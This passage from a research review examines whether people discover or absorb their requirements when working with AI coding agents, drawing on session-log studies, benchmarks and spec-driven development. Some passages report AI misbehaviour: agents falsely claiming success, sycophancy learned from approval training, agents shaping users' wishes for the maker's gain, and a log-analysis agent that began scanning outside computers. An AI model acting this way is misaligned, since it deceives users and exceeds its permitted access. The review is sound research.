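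In emails that Sugden published, Kahneman described a case where people did converge on one answer. The question was whether they would still pay to get into a theatre if they arrived and found they had lost either their ticket or the same amount in cash. People who considered the lost ticket first often said no, then changed to yes when they considered the lost cash. People who considered the lost cash first said yes, and still said yes when they considered the lost ticket. But when Kahneman showed people that they had answered differently depending on whether a problem described lives saved or lives lost, they were dumbfounded and couldn't say which answer was right. These were informal observations, but they suggest that people have an answer to discover for some questions and not for others.

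Researchers could test this by randomly giving clinic owners a booking page with a 12-hour or 48-hour notice period, then later letting them all try both. The first page probably influenced their choice if the groups stayed at 12 and 48 hours, but probably didn't determine it if both settled on about 24. The owners might also all insist on some notice but disagree about how much, which would mean they discovered that they wanted a notice period but took its length from the page. A third group should use one page throughout and be asked twice how much notice they want, to show how much answers vary even when the page stays the same.

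The groups could still agree only because the final version suggests 24 hours to everyone. They could also fail to agree because their first page stopped them from seriously considering the alternative, as in design fixation.

### Do they still endorse the change later?

Kahneman's emails also suggest another test. He thought people often feel that some of their choices express their "true self" better than others, usually those they made calmly and with time to reflect. A month later, after learning that the agent had added the original waiting list as an extra, the clinic owner could compare pages with and without one and say whether she still wants it. Sugden doubts that people have such stable views about their true selves. The owner might answer differently on a quiet Sunday than after a morning of empty slots.

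Even if a person later firmly endorses a wish, that wouldn't show where the wish came from. Ariely and colleagues found that the effect of an arbitrary price didn't fade with experience, and people in choice-blindness studies defend choices they never made. Later endorsement does show whether a person accepts the wish as their own. That may be a better guide to what to build than the wish's origin, since people acquire many tastes from others and don't regret them.

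Combining the two tests gives four possible results:

| Owners who saw different first pages | A month later | Most likely explanation |
|---|---|---|
| Come to want the same thing | Still want it | Discovery |
| Come to want the same thing | No longer want it | A shared first reaction that wore off |
| Still want different things | Still want them | Influence that they accept |
| Still want different things | No longer want them | Influence that wore off |

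None of the recent studies of people judging AI outputs has run both tests. Szymanski and colleagues recorded people's criteria before and after they saw outputs, but showed everyone the same ones. Zhang and colleagues followed people over time, but did not start them with different outputs.

### When the maker benefits from approval

The difference between discovery and influence matters more when the maker of the result benefits from the user's approval. Suppose the company behind the clinic's agent earns money whenever an owner keeps an extra feature. It could build features she already wants or get her to want ones that are cheap to build. The number of features she keeps wouldn't show which it had done.

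This can happen without anyone intending it. Training an AI system on users' approval can reward persuasion and flattery as well as good work. Zhang and colleagues give the example of GPT-4o, which learned to agree with users too much after OpenAI updated it based on users' preferences. Formal models of AI systems that change what people want describe this incentive more precisely.

A company may not see the problem in its own figures. Wu trained *reward models*, programs that predict which answers people will prefer, on data with some of the preferences deliberately reversed. When half were reversed, choosing the answer with the highest predicted score worked no better than choosing at random. But the predicted scores still rose as the program had more answers to choose from, so a company that looked only at those scores would have thought its answers were improving. Real preference data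 is unlikely to be that corrupted.

Asking users later whether they still approve is only a limited check, because a maker that can influence a wish may also be able to sustain it. A convergence test, which checks whether people shown different versions come to want the same thing, is harder to pass through persuasion, as long as someone other than the maker chooses the versions. If the agent's developer designs every version of the booking page, all the owners may come to want a waiting list because every version promoted one.

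## What do records of work with coding agents show about changing requests?

Experiments on preferences show that people sometimes discover what they want and sometimes form a preference based on what they see, but the experiments don't measure how often either happens in ordinary work. Logs of coding agent sessions make this easier to study because they contain the original request, the agent's response and whatever the developer asked for next. Researchers have analysed tens of thousands of these sessions.

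### Three studies of two sets of logs

Tang, Chen and colleagues (2026) collected 74,998 messages from 11,579 chat sessions by 899 developers for *Programming by Chat*. The developers used Cursor or GitHub Copilot, AI assistants that work inside a code editor, and SpecStory, which saves each chat as a file in the project. They had published their projects, including the chats, on the code-sharing site GitHub. Two-thirds of the projects had a single contributor.

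*SWE-chat* (Baumann, Padmakumar and colleagues, 2026) uses logs from developers who installed a logging tool from the company Entire and agreed to make their logs public. The collection keeps growing, and the September 2026 release has almost 18,000 sessions from more than 700 projects. About 69 percent of the sessions used Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, and about 16 percent came from Entire's own project. The tool links sessions to *commits*, the versions of the code that developers save to a project's history, so researchers can see how much of an agent's code people kept.

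The third study, *How Coding Agents Fail Their Users* (Tang, Chen and colleagues, 2026), shares many researchers with *Programming by Chat* and reuses both sources. The team downloaded the SpecStory chats again about eight weeks later, this time including agents that run outside an editor, and added 5,785 sessions from SWE-chat's first release. In the combined 20,574 sessions, they found 16,118 episodes of misalignment, which they define as a visible breakdown that a developer had to correct. When this study agrees with the other two, it may do so simply because all three looked at many of the same conversations.

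All three studies used AI models to label the messages and checked samples of the labels by hand. The people in the logs are also unusual, because they were willing to publish their chats and many were programming for themselves, with no client to misunderstand. They probably knew more than a clinic owner would about what software can do and which questions to settle first.

### Requests that arrive in instalments

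In *Programming by Chat*, developers asked for something new in only 5.86 percent of messages. In another 24.84 percent they asked the assistant to adjust or refine existing code, and in 7.21 percent they redirected it because its code ran but didn't do what they meant. (A message could have more than one label.) Tang and colleagues conclude that developers specify a task gradually, by refining what the assistant produces, instead of describing it all at the start. But opening messages were about twice as long as later ones and four times as likely to include a request for something new.

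This shows that developers state some requirements late in the conversation, but they may have thought of them earlier. The clinic owner could write a list of ten features and ask for them one at a time to test each before moving on. Her messages would look like one new request followed by nine modifications, even though she had known all ten from the start.

Tang and colleagues attribute this back-and-forth either to the assistant departing from what the developer intended or to the requirements changing. Requirements changed when the developer's goal shifted ("Can we convert back to cmdliner?") or when another part of the system changed. For example, one developer had added a course-name field to a program's data storage and needed the user interface to match. The paper doesn't include a count of how many messages came from each source.

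It does describe developers' corrections and fault reports as introducing "previously unarticulated constraints". That is accurate, but a constraint can be unarticulated because nobody mentioned it or because nobody had thought of it. One developer's whole correction was "sans tiret", French for "without a hyphen". The developer may always have disliked hyphens there, or may have had no opinion until they saw one.

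### What counts as pushback?

The most quoted figures come from SWE-chat. A *turn* is one user message and the agent's response, and *pushback* is a user's correction, rejection or failure report in response to the agent's work. In the Claude Code sessions, Baumann and colleagues found pushback in 45.7 percent of turns. Users interrupted the agent in a further 4.5 percent, and the agent stopped to ask for clarification in only about 3 percent.

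Pushback includes reports such as "it's still crashing", where the developer wants what they wanted before, so these figures don't measure how often people change their requests. In *Programming by Chat*, messages reporting failures were more than three times as common as messages redirecting the assistant. The "correction" category is also mixed. The instructions for the AI labeller give as examples both "I said X not Y", where the developer had already stated the requirement, and "actually, let's do X instead", where the developer has changed course.

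The definition also leaves out many changes. The same instructions class "change the button color to blue" and "good, also add unit tests" as normal progress. Someone who discovers a requirement on seeing a result could easily phrase it that way. If the clinic owner made her four requests politely, researchers using the three coding schemes would probably label them like this:

| Request | *Programming by Chat* | SWE-chat | Misalignment study |
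|---|---|---|---|
| Block Sundays, because the clinic is closed | Redirects the assistant | Correction | Episode caused by an underspecified instruction |
| Require 24 hours' notice | Modification | Not pushback | No episode |
| Put the waiting list on every day | Modification | Not pushback | No episode |
| Ask patients for consent | Modification | Not pushback | No episode |

Only the communication gap would count as pushback. If she had written "patients shouldn't be able to cancel an hour before", the 24-hour rule might count too, although she would have discovered it in the same way. So discovery could be common even if it accounts for a small share of pushback.

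The labels are also rough. Two people agreed 94 percent of the time on whether a message was pushback at all, but the AI model that labelled the full dataset matched the agreed human labels 79 percent of the time. Baumann and colleagues warn against taking such labels at face value.

In SWE-chat, pushback stayed about as common from January to September 2026, although AI models improved rapidly over those months. If most pushback came from agents' mistakes, it should have become rarer, unless developers also gave agents harder jobs or became more demanding, as the Chatbot Arena voters did. Pushback was especially common in work on user interfaces, at 74 percent. That fits the old idea that people know a good screen when they see it, but faults on a screen are also easier to notice than faults deep in a program.

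### Users who change their minds

Baumann and colleagues also had an AI model sort the users in each session into types. The most common type was the *expert nitpicker*, who keeps a stable goal and corrects how the agent carries it out. *Mind changers*, who redirect the goal partway through, accounted for 4.6 percent of sessions in which the agent wrote nearly all the committed code and 8.0 percent of other sessions, or between 6 and 7 percent overall.

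At face value, this is good evidence that discovery explains only a small share of changes to requests, because most users seem to know what they are building and keep correcting the details. But people also discover details. The clinic owner's 24-hour rule didn't change the purpose of her booking page, so the model would probably class her as a nitpicker, or at least not as a mind changer.

The two types are hard to tell apart even in the paper's own example. A developer first asked the agent to hide a command in a program and later asked it to remove the command. Baumann and colleagues treat this as a change of goal, but the developer could have wanted to keep users away from the command all along. Two people agreed on the type in 79 percent of sessions, and the model matched their agreed answer in 69 percent. With that many errors, the true share of mind changers could easily be half or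 twice the reported share.

Each session also gets only one label, for the user's dominant behaviour, so the labels miss a single change of mind among many small corrections. Other changes happen between sessions. In *Programming by Chat*, more than half the sessions had three messages or fewer, and developers often continued the same task in a fresh chat. The clinic owner would have noticed the late cancellations weeks after the first version and asked for the rule in a new session, where the request would not look like a change of mind.

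The lower rate in sessions where the agent wrote nearly everything is also ambiguous. People may hand over more of the work when they are sure what they want, or they may notice fewer decisions when they aren't involved in writing the code.

Of the turns that users interrupted, 14.7 percent ended just as Claude Code had finished a plan and was about to start building, a step that makes up only 0.1 percent of the agent's actions overall. Baumann and colleagues infer that users often redirect the agent at this point, before it changes any code. Reading the plan may prompt new requirements, much as a sketch does for an architect, but users may also be objecting because the agent misread a clear request.

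### Causes of misalignment

Of the three, only the misalignment study assigns a cause to each breakdown, so it comes closest to counting discoveries. Tang and colleagues used an AI model to label the causes, and it assigned two causes to 6 percent of episodes.

| Cause | Share of episodes | Could the developer have been discovering a requirement? |
|---|---|---|
| The agent didn't follow a clear instruction | 36.49% | Unlikely |
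| Cannot determine | 26.85% | Sometimes |
| The instruction was underspecified | 15.36% | Yes, but it could also be a communication gap |
| The agent acted before checking the project | 11.11% | Unlikely |
| The agent did more than the developer asked | 9.47% | Sometimes |
| The agent lost track of earlier messages | 4.30% | Unlikely |
| The agent's habits overrode a stated preference | 2.44% | Unlikely |

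The most common cause, found in more than a third of the episodes, was that the agent ignored a requirement the developer had already stated. Some developers had to repeat an instruction several times. This is evidence against the idea that a large share of the episodes came from developers discovering what they wanted during implementation.

In this study, an underspecified instruction is a request that left meaningful room for interpretation and that the agent then misinterpreted. In one case, a developer working on a page of popular memes asked, "could we paginate?" The agent made the page load more memes as the visitor scrolled down, and called this pagination. The developer then asked, "how do i navigate to the next page!?"

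This developer may have already pictured numbered pages and thought that "paginate" made this clear, which would be a communication gap. Or they may have only wanted the long list broken up somehow, and discovered that they disliked endless scrolling when they couldn't find a "next" button. The transcript fits both accounts. The researchers' definition concerns the wording of the request, and people can write the same vague request with or without a precise picture in mind.

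Episodes where the agent did too much can be just as ambiguous. Another developer asked why the second slide of a presentation was in landscape. The agent took this as a complaint and changed the slides' shape, and the developer replied that the whole presentation should be widescreen landscape. They may have wanted that from the beginning or decided it only when they saw the alternative.

The cause labels are among the least reliable in the study. Two researchers agreed on the causes in 65 percent of the episodes they both labelled, and the AI model matched their final answer in 72 percent.

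### What the logs leave out

Most of the 26.85 percent of episodes with no known cause probably don't involve developers discovering what they wanted. A large part of them involve faulty code or an agent falsely reporting success. In both groups, nearly half of the cause labels were "cannot determine", which usually meant that nobody could tell why the agent had made the mistake. The developer's wish, such as a feature that worked, was often clear.

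The study probably misses more discoveries because of what the researchers chose to count. Tang and colleagues included only instructions and intentions, leaving out preferences, desires, interests and values because chat logs can't reliably show them. They also required visible pushback. Their first pass produced 29,896 candidate episodes, and a second pass rejected 46 percent. About a fifth of the rejected episodes had been flagged as the agent misreading the developer's intention but contained no correction from the developer. These rules make sense for a study of agents' failures, but they exclude anyone who saw the result, then wanted something new and asked for it without complaint.

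Developers can also change the code themselves without telling the agent. In the SWE-chat sessions where agents contributed code that the researchers could trace, people deleted 29.8 percent of the agents' lines before committing. Some of those lines were presumably temporary or bad, but others may have done what the developer had asked for and no longer wanted. The chat may not include the reason for a deletion.

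The dataset omits sessions in which the developer abandoned everything the agent produced, because there is no commit to attach the log to. These may include sessions in which someone saw a working feature and realised that they didn't want it.

### How much pushback reflects discovery?

The underspecified and undetermined episodes add up to about 42 percent, but discovery could explain more than that, because more than a quarter of the cause labels may be wrong and some discoveries could be in the other categories. Many other discoveries may be missing from the data altogether. The data also give no useful lower limit on discovery's share, since every underspecified request could have come from someone who knew exactly what they wanted.

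Any estimate therefore depends on guesses about the ambiguous categories. If half of the underspecified episodes and a tenth of the undetermined ones were discoveries, discovery would explain about 10 percent of all episodes. If a fifth of the underspecified episodes and none of the undetermined ones were, it would explain about 3 percent. If the shares were four-fifths and three-tenths, it would explain about 20 percent. For visible pushback, a share between 3 and 20 percent seems plausible, though nobody has measured it.

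An estimate in this range means that most complaints about agents' work concern things the developer had already said, could have said if asked, or took for granted, such as code that runs. It doesn't mean that developers knew most of their late requirements at the start, because ordinary modifications were more than three times as common as redirections in *Programming by Chat*, and nobody has sorted those modifications by where they came from.

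### Developers who underspecify on purpose

Developers' own accounts suggest that some of these modifications come from discovering what they want during implementation. *How developers split roles among them and a coding agent* (Ververs, Dadkhah and Prechelt, 2026) analyses what four well-known programmers wrote in 2025 about working with agents, and reports a survey of 242 developers conducted in August and September 2026.

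One of the four, Peter Steinberger, often gives the agent a request that he calls "woefully under-spec" when he works on user interfaces. He then adds requests as he watches the result take shape in his browser. He says he rarely has "a complete picture of what I want" and that his rough idea often changes drastically as he explores the problem. He also describes agents building something interesting that he hadn't thought of, which he keeps and develops. In those cases, the agents seem to have influenced what he wanted more than they helped him discover it.

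A log of Steinberger's sessions would probably contain many modifications and little pushback. A labeller might call his first request underspecified, but wouldn't know that he had left it vague deliberately. A more detailed request would have defeated his purpose, since he was using the first version to find out what to ask for.

Armin Ronacher, by contrast, had run systems similar to the one he was building and "knew what I wanted". Even so, he once talked himself into a more complicated foundation than he wanted and later had an AI model help him redo it. Simon Willison prefers to start with his own detailed specification because he finds code much easier to review when he has already decided what it should do.

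Mitchell Hashimoto's account shows how researchers could misread a log. He was adding update notices to Ghostty, his terminal program, and wanted them in the bar at the top of the window. For some window styles, neither he nor the agent could make this work, so he moved the notices to the bottom right corner. He still seems to have preferred the top of the window and had learned only that he couldn't put them there, but someone labelling the log might class the move as a change of mind.

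Ververs and colleagues conclude that these engineers form their goals by specifying, prototyping and interpreting failures, rather than simply knowing what they want and passing it on. That describes Steinberger better than Ronacher, but a sample of four people who blog about their methods can't show which of the two is more typical. The bloggers also chose what to write about, and a published account may make a project sound more deliberate than it was.

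The survey is broader but less direct. Among the 171 respondents who used coding agents at least monthly, 83 percent said that deciding what a task must achieve should be entirely or mainly the human's job, and 84 percent would leave throwaway prototypes entirely or mainly to the agent. These answers are equally consistent with developers using an agent's prototypes to work out their criteria and with developers setting the criteria first, because the survey asked who should do each task, not in what order.

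Respondents said they would work differently when a task was less clear. For a familiar task with an easily checked result, 34 percent of agent users preferred close collaboration to a clean division of labour, compared with 78 percent for a task involving unfamiliar code or subtle requirements. The question combined unfamiliar code with subtle requirements, so we can't tell which mattered more. The sample wasn't representative, and nearly two-thirds of those who named a country worked in Germany.

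### A study that would measure discovery

In *Programming by Chat*, Tang and colleagues suggest asking developers afterwards which of the assistant's responses they considered failures, and why. That would help, but the choice-blindness experiments give reason to distrust explanations people offer afterwards. A better study would record what people want before the agent starts.

The researchers could recruit people about to begin their own projects and have each write a request in the usual way. They would then describe concrete cases to half the participants, such as a patient cancelling an hour before an appointment, and ask what should happen. "I don't mind" and "I haven't decided" would be acceptable answers. The other half would get no such questions, because being asked can itself lead someone to decide on a requirement.

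Participants would then work with an agent for several weeks, while software recorded the chats and any changes they made to the code by hand. At each change, the participant would give a one-line reason. Other researchers, who hadn't seen those reasons, would compare the change with the participant's earlier answers. If the clinic owner had said at the start that nobody should be able to book on a Sunday, her later request to block Sundays would count as a communication gap or a failure by the agent. If she had said she hadn't decided about late cancellations, the 24-hour rule would count as a discovery, or as influence if the page had suggested the number.

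To separate those two, the agent could randomly give each participant one of two reasonable first versions. The group that heard no cases would show how many changes people make when nobody questions them first. If the questioned group made far fewer changes, conversation alone could have brought out many of the late requirements. Simulated users whose goals are fixed before the test begins can't replace the participants.

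An easier study could use the existing logs. In nearly 7 percent of the messages in *Programming by Chat*, developers asked for documentation, often plans, requirements and progress notes that they kept in their projects. GitHub stores dated versions of such files, so researchers could check whether a late request already appeared in an earlier plan. If it did, the developer hadn't just discovered it, but the developer might also have known about a request that the plan left out. The assistant also wrote many of these plans, so a requirement in one of them may have been the assistant's idea.

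## Can an AI system obtain the full requirements by asking before it starts?

An agent that questioned its user thoroughly before writing any code might prevent many of the late requests in these session logs. Agents could ask much more than they do now, since Claude Code rarely stopped to ask for clarification in SWE-chat.

The main reason for optimism is that an AI system can ask questions at a lower cost than a human analyst. An analyst's time is expensive, so interviews tend to end before the analyst has asked everything. The British Aerospace team that used a formal language asked extra questions about data and exceptional conditions. An agent can produce questions like those in seconds, after reading whatever files already exist. It can describe a patient who cancels a ten o'clock appointment at nine and ask what should happen, which is easier to answer than a request for a list of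 rules. The clinic owner couldn't have listed the twelve behaviours that had to be decided for her booking page, but an AI model that has learned from descriptions of thousands of booking systems might come close.

The agent can also write up the answers for her approval. An O'Reilly article recommends asking one agent to draft the smallest specification that another could safely build from, including edge cases and open questions. A different agent then checks it for contradictions and for ways to meet the written criteria while defeating their purpose.

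All this could still fail if the agent asks the wrong questions or the person has no answers yet. Nearly all available tests are about the agent's questions.

### From a statement of intent to code

Companies that make coding tools have built this idea into *spec-driven development*, in which a person and an agent agree on a written specification before the agent builds anything.

A guide from Anthropic describes a process in which a person first explains a problem in their own words. Claude, the company's AI model, asks about scope, users, constraints and what success would look like. It then writes a short file called intent.md, which the person corrects. In the guide's example, customers phone to ask where their insurance claims are. The file contains a proposal to show claim status on a website and an open question about whether outside loss adjusters need access too.

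GitHub's *Spec-driven development with AI* (2025) introduced Spec Kit, a free set of tools that takes a request through the remaining steps:

1. The person describes what they want and why. The agent expands this into a detailed specification of who will use the software and how, without choosing any technology.
2. The agent looks for gaps in the specification, asks about them and updates the document. Microsoft's *Examine the GitHub Spec Kit* lists a separate command for this.
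3. The person supplies technical constraints, and the agent writes a plan.
4. The agent breaks the plan into small tasks that it can build and test separately.
5. The agent carries out the tasks, and the person reviews the changes.

The person also has to check each document before the agent moves on. GitHub claims that this process turns vague prompts into clear intent that agents can reliably carry out, but it offers no measurements. Anthropic expects the time from first conversation to agreed intent file to fall from several weeks to hours. Both companies are describing their own products. GitHub describes the specification as something that changes as people learn about their users, and doesn't claim that the first version will be complete. It advises people to update the document and have the agent regenerate the plan.

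Independent evidence is only starting to appear. For *Spec-Driven Development as Prescribed and as Practiced*, Agarwal, Singhal and colleagues (2026) interviewed 21 practitioners, eight of whom had built such tools, and studied Reddit discussions and 266 active software projects. Practitioners said that specifications made agents more reliable but took more effort to plan and review. Many used them selectively, mainly for new features. The evidence of benefits is self-reported, because the project files couldn't show effort or reasons.

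Agarwal and colleagues also suggest that individuals may benefit from clarifying their intent before delegating. If so, some of the improvement comes from the person thinking through the problem, as Berry and Wing's conjecture about a second pass would predict, and not from the agent reading a longer document.

*The EPIC Framework for Spec-Driven Development* found that projects with better specifications had fewer bugs per thousand lines of code, but the correlation was weak (−0.18, where −1 is a perfect relationship). Careful teams probably write both better specifications and better code. One participant doubted that anybody would read everything the agents wrote, which is a serious problem for a method that relies on human approval to catch misunderstandings. According to the O'Reilly article, an agent that follows a flawed specification can produce software that looks coherent and passes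 its tests, which makes the mistake harder to trace.

### Nine models and a simulated client

*SWE-Clar* (Li, Wang and colleagues, 2026) tests how well agents question a client. Its 100 tasks are based on real jobs from the freelance marketplace Upwork, each of which paid at least $4,000. The agent receives an incomplete request and some project files, and it can ask as many questions as it likes of a client simulated by an AI model. Another AI model checks the client's replies before the agent sees them. Once the agent chooses to stop asking, it gets no more help.

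Two separate runs then start from this conversation. In one, the agent builds the software, and the *implementation score* is the percentage of tasks in which that software passes every acceptance test. In the other, the agent answers questions about what the client wants. There are 512 questions across the 100 tasks, and the *clarification score* is the agent's average mark, with half marks for incomplete answers. Li and colleagues kept the runs apart because the agent would learn from a question about refunds, for example, that refunds mattered.

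GPT-6 Astra scored highest on both measures, with 67 percent on implementation and 87.5 percent on clarification. The other eight models scored between 39 and 63 percent on implementation and between 71.8 and 84.3 percent on clarification. When a model answered a question about a requirement correctly, its code passed the tests for that requirement 86 to 91 percent of the time, depending on the model, compared with 34 to 68 percent after a wrong answer.

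For two of the cheaper models, Li and colleagues also changed how the agent learned the requirements. The table gives the percentage of tasks that passed every test.

| What the agent had to go on | GPT-5.6 Luna | GLM-5.3 Flash |
|---|---|---|
| The incomplete request only | 6 | 5 |
| Questions to the client while coding | 26 | 13 |
| Questions to the client before coding | 49 | 39 |
| Complete requirements from the start | 75 | 71 |

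Asking questions first closed 62 percent of the gap between the incomplete request and the complete requirements for GPT-5.6 Luna, and 52 percent for GLM-5.3 Flash. Even with every requirement in writing, Luna failed exactly a quarter of the tasks and GLM-5.3 Flash failed more than a quarter, so the client's omissions did not cause those failures.

The agents also stopped asking too soon, even though the optimistic case relies on their unlimited patience. Depending on the model, they obtained full details of only 34 to 54 percent of the hidden requirements on average. The saved conversations contain 4,418 questions, or about five per task if they all came from the main comparison of nine models.

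Part of this shortfall comes from the rules of the test. The agents' instructions discouraged them from opening with a general questionnaire, and the simulated client would answer focused questions but not list all the requirements at once. A real client might volunteer much more, or might lose patience after a few questions. Better models will probably ask better questions, so these percentages may soon be out of date.

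### What the simulated client already knew

A more basic limitation, which better models won't remove, is that the simulated client had a complete set of answers before the conversation began. Li and colleagues took the requirements from the original job request and the recorded conversations between the real client and freelancer, using the client's final confirmed version of any requirement that had changed in those conversations. A simulated client could therefore state at the start what a real client might have settled weeks into the job. If the clinic owner had been one of the Upwork clients, her simulated counterpart would have known about the 24-hour rule before the booking page existed.

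So every hidden requirement in SWE-Clar is a communication gap by design. The scores measure how well an agent closes such gaps but can't show whether a person could have answered the same questions. Li and colleagues also left out design-oriented jobs that were hard to judge objectively. Clients for those jobs are probably the most likely to say they'll know what they want when they see it.

The result about timing has the same weakness. Both models did much worse when they could ask questions while coding, and Li and colleagues suggest that new answers got mixed up with the agent's earlier assumptions. But the main reason to ask a real person later is that seeing some of the work can improve their answers. The simulated client's answers couldn't improve in this way, so late questions risked confusing the agent with no chance of getting a better answer.

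The original Upwork conversations give a little more evidence about real people. In conversations where requirements emerged after the initial request, an average of 69 percent of those requirements appeared in the first quarter of the recorded exchange. Clients could apparently supply much of the missing detail near the start, which favours asking early. The remaining 31 percent may include things clients forgot to mention as well as things they hadn't decided. Li and colleagues caution that the timestamps don't show when the freelancer began coding, so some of the early requirements could be reactions to a first version.

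### The same requirements, at once or in stages

A second benchmark is closer to how people work with agents because the requests arrive over time. *Benchmarking Coding Agents under Evolving Requirements* (Feng, Wu and colleagues, 2026) presents 61 tasks built from 34 existing software projects. In one task, the user of a drawing program first asks for a menu that creates connected shapes, and later wants the connecting lines to reroute when someone drags a shape.

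Twelve models each attempted every task under three conditions. The agent received all the requirements at once, received them in stages, or received them in stages along with reports of anything that didn't work. In the third condition, it could try to correct its work up to twice per stage. The final requirements and tests were the same in all three conditions.

| How the agent received the requirements | Tasks completed, all models | Tasks completed, GPT-6 Astra |
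|---|---|---|
| Everything at once | 40.3% | 59.0% |
| In stages | 51.6% | 68.9% |
| In stages, with corrections | 64.1% | 72.1% |

All 12 models did better when they received the requirements in stages than all at once, and better still with corrections. Feng and colleagues fixed the final requirements in advance, and their system released each one on schedule unless the agent had already met it. Since no one was discovering their goals during the test, the results don't show that people discover goals gradually or should therefore reveal them gradually.

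The results show that agents may work better in stages even for someone who knows exactly what they want. This could be because an agent handles a few requirements at a time more reliably, or simply because it gets more attempts. An agent with all the requirements had one coding session, while an agent working in stages returned to the code with each new request. Giving the first agent the same number of extra sessions to check its own work would help to separate these explanations. The corrections also increased the average number of tokens (the units of text that models process) by 47 percent. When a stage failed its tests and the agent received a report, it fixed the whole stage within two attempts only 15.4 percent of the time.

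These results seem to conflict with SWE-Clar, where information that arrived during coding did harm. The difference may be that Feng and colleagues' agents received each new requirement without having to ask, whereas the SWE-Clar agents had to notice what was missing while coding.

Feng and colleagues also checked how many later requirements an agent could have predicted. Of 147 groups of requirements that came after the opening request, 85 went in a new direction or depended on information that wasn't available earlier. Earlier requests pointed towards 42 of the other 62, but only 16 of those 42 were definite and safe enough to build in advance.

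This is strong evidence against relying on agents to guess what comes next. It is much weaker evidence about asking, because the reviewers judged what an agent could infer from earlier requests, not what a user could have answered. Most users of a drawing program could immediately answer the question "What should happen to the line when someone drags a shape?" Other requirements would be harder to discover by asking. In one task, a request about checking software modules is followed by a request for a tool that formats lengths of time, which questions about modules would not reveal. The agent would have to ask whether the user wanted anything else, and the user would have to think of the tool.

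### Simulating users who react

A simulated client would be more useful if it could respond to what the agent built, as a person does. In *SWE-WhatIf*, Kim, Wu and Kim (2026) tried to create one from recordings of real users' sessions with an agent. An AI model reads a session and lists what the user wanted, how the user judged whether the agent had delivered it, and what led the user to raise or drop each request. A simulated user then works with a different agent and makes a request only when the conditions that prompted it in the original session recur. For example, if the real user complained that the agent had saved its changes too early, the simulated user complains only if the new agent also saves too early.

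Kim and colleagues tested this on 89 sessions, most of them from the kinds of public logs that other researchers have used to count pushback. At each point in a session, they compared the simulated reply with the real user's. An AI judge gave the simulated replies an average of 53.2 out of 100 for similarity in content and style. That fell to 44.9 when the simulator had to write three replies in a row. The best rival system, which had the user's actual later messages in its instructions, scored 51.3 and 40.4.

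Sixteen developers then looked at simulations of themselves. They marked 49 percent of the replies as sounding like them, 38 percent as partly like them and 13 percent as not like them. Thirteen of the 16 agreed that the simulation asked for things and reacted as they would. But in 52 percent of the replayed sessions from the main tests, the simulated user asked for work the real user had never requested.

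The simulated user improves on a client with a fixed list because its requests depend on events. Of the 58 tasks used to compare five models, 23 included at least one request that the user would make only in a particular situation, such as after a failed test. Not all 23 show a user discovering a new goal, since someone who asks for a fix after a failed test probably wanted working code all along.

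Kim and colleagues also acknowledge that their simulated user can't form a new wish. It can only reproduce discoveries and influences from the recording, so if a different agent adds something the recorded user never commented on, the simulated user ignores it. A simulation of the clinic owner built from a session without a waiting list would see the new button and never ask for it on other days.

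### Systems for drawing out intent

Some researchers have focused on helping people think before an agent builds, instead of testing agents against simulated clients. *Capturing Design Intent Before The Code* (Krijgsman, Maillette de Buy Wenniger and Maathuis, 2026) describes Sdlicit, a system that asks software engineers Socratic questions. It turns a client's brief into a formal statement of work, then takes the engineer through the main design decisions one field at a time. It challenges the engineer's assumptions and requires them to defend their intent. It produces a specification only after this questioning, and includes short scenarios that programmers can turn into tests.

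Having to defend a choice may lead someone to reconsider it, so this approach could do more than collect existing answers. The published evaluation doesn't test whether this happens. Krijgsman and colleagues report that the system's text scored 0.974 out of 1 for faithfulness to the reference documents it retrieved, and that the system averaged 85.6 links between related documents, compared with 15.8 for a conventional workflow. An AI judge found a fair match between the design decisions the system generated and the known ones.

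None of these measures shows whether the specification captured what anybody wanted. If the engineer misunderstood the client at the start, every scenario in a densely linked set of documents would repeat the misunderstanding. The links would help someone find everything that needed changing, but only after they noticed the mistake.

Tacheny, Mens and Mahmoudi (2026), in *Mind the Intent Gap*, focus more on knowledge spread across a team. They define the *intent gap* as whatever a team wants but hasn't written down. Colleagues used to fill such gaps by remembering earlier discussions or asking each other, while an agent tends to guess. They also describe how using AI to write and summarize documents can obscure intent. One person has an agent expand a three-line need into forty pages, the next has another agent reduce it to five bullet points, and nobody reads the full document.

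The CAIA method has seven steps. A project leader describes the change, specialists analyse it, other specialists review it independently, and the group meets to agree on the intent. One person then directs the agent that builds the change, the group checks the result, and the team updates a shared record of its decisions. Nobody can alter the written intent while the agent is building. If the group understands the change differently after seeing the result, the work goes back to the earlier steps. The group can also deliberately leave parts of the solution open and decide them together during the build.

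So CAIA tries to get everything the team knows into writing, but it also expects people to learn from the result. There is very little evidence for it so far. About ten employees of the software company Ni2, where Tacheny works, have used the method to open 19 changes, some of them unfinished, and most of the employees described it positively. Tacheny and colleagues plan a controlled experiment with students. The teachers will give every group the same series of changes to make, so the experiment will probably reveal more about misunderstandings than about students working out what they want.

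### Teams that build something first

People who build AI agents for a living often start before they have a full specification. Cannavale, Della Porta and colleagues (2026), in *Engineering Requirements for Generative AI Agents*, interviewed 36 of them and proposed a theory called BARD, for Behavioral Agent Requirement Discovery. Usually, a team works out roughly what the client needs, builds an agent, watches how it behaves and revises the requirements. The early conversations seldom produced a written specification and more often led to a *minimum viable product*, a first version with just enough features to be useful.

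One participant's team builds such a version on the spot after a client describes a problem. The participant said it is meant to help the client understand what the team's platform could do. That may help clients discover what they need, but it is also a sales demonstration, and some of their later requirements may come from what they saw.

Teams discovered other requirements when their agents failed. One team added a rule against unfounded confidence after reviewing its agent's mistakes. Another told an agent to act as an analyst and study logs, but the agent began writing programs to scan computers outside the organisation. The participant who reported this proposed rewriting the agent's instructions. Cannavale and colleagues call these latent requirements and say that failures reveal them.

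They are new to the team's documents, but not necessarily to the people. Anyone asked beforehand whether the log analyser should scan strangers' computers would presumably have said no. As with double bookings at the clinic, the difficulty was thinking to ask. An agent that knew well how such systems fail might have asked on the first day.

The interviews are still a serious challenge to the idea of asking for everything first. But AI agents don't always behave the same way twice, so a client can't easily picture what an agent will do or specify in advance how much error is acceptable. Building early is therefore especially likely to help with agents, and the pattern may be weaker for ordinary software like a booking page. Even in these interviews, one participant on a small, clearly defined project wrote a simple specification at the start and found the requirements "pretty spot on". The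 findings also depend on what practitioners said about their own work, since Cannavale and colleagues didn't observe the teams or examine their documents.

### What questions can recover

Questions can uncover what a person already knows and can put into words, such as the clinic's Sunday closing. SWE-Clar suggests that agents currently miss many such requirements because they stop asking too soon. Better training or a longer checklist could reduce this problem. Questions work less well for tacit knowledge like the maritime surveyors', and they can't replace the experience of using the result.

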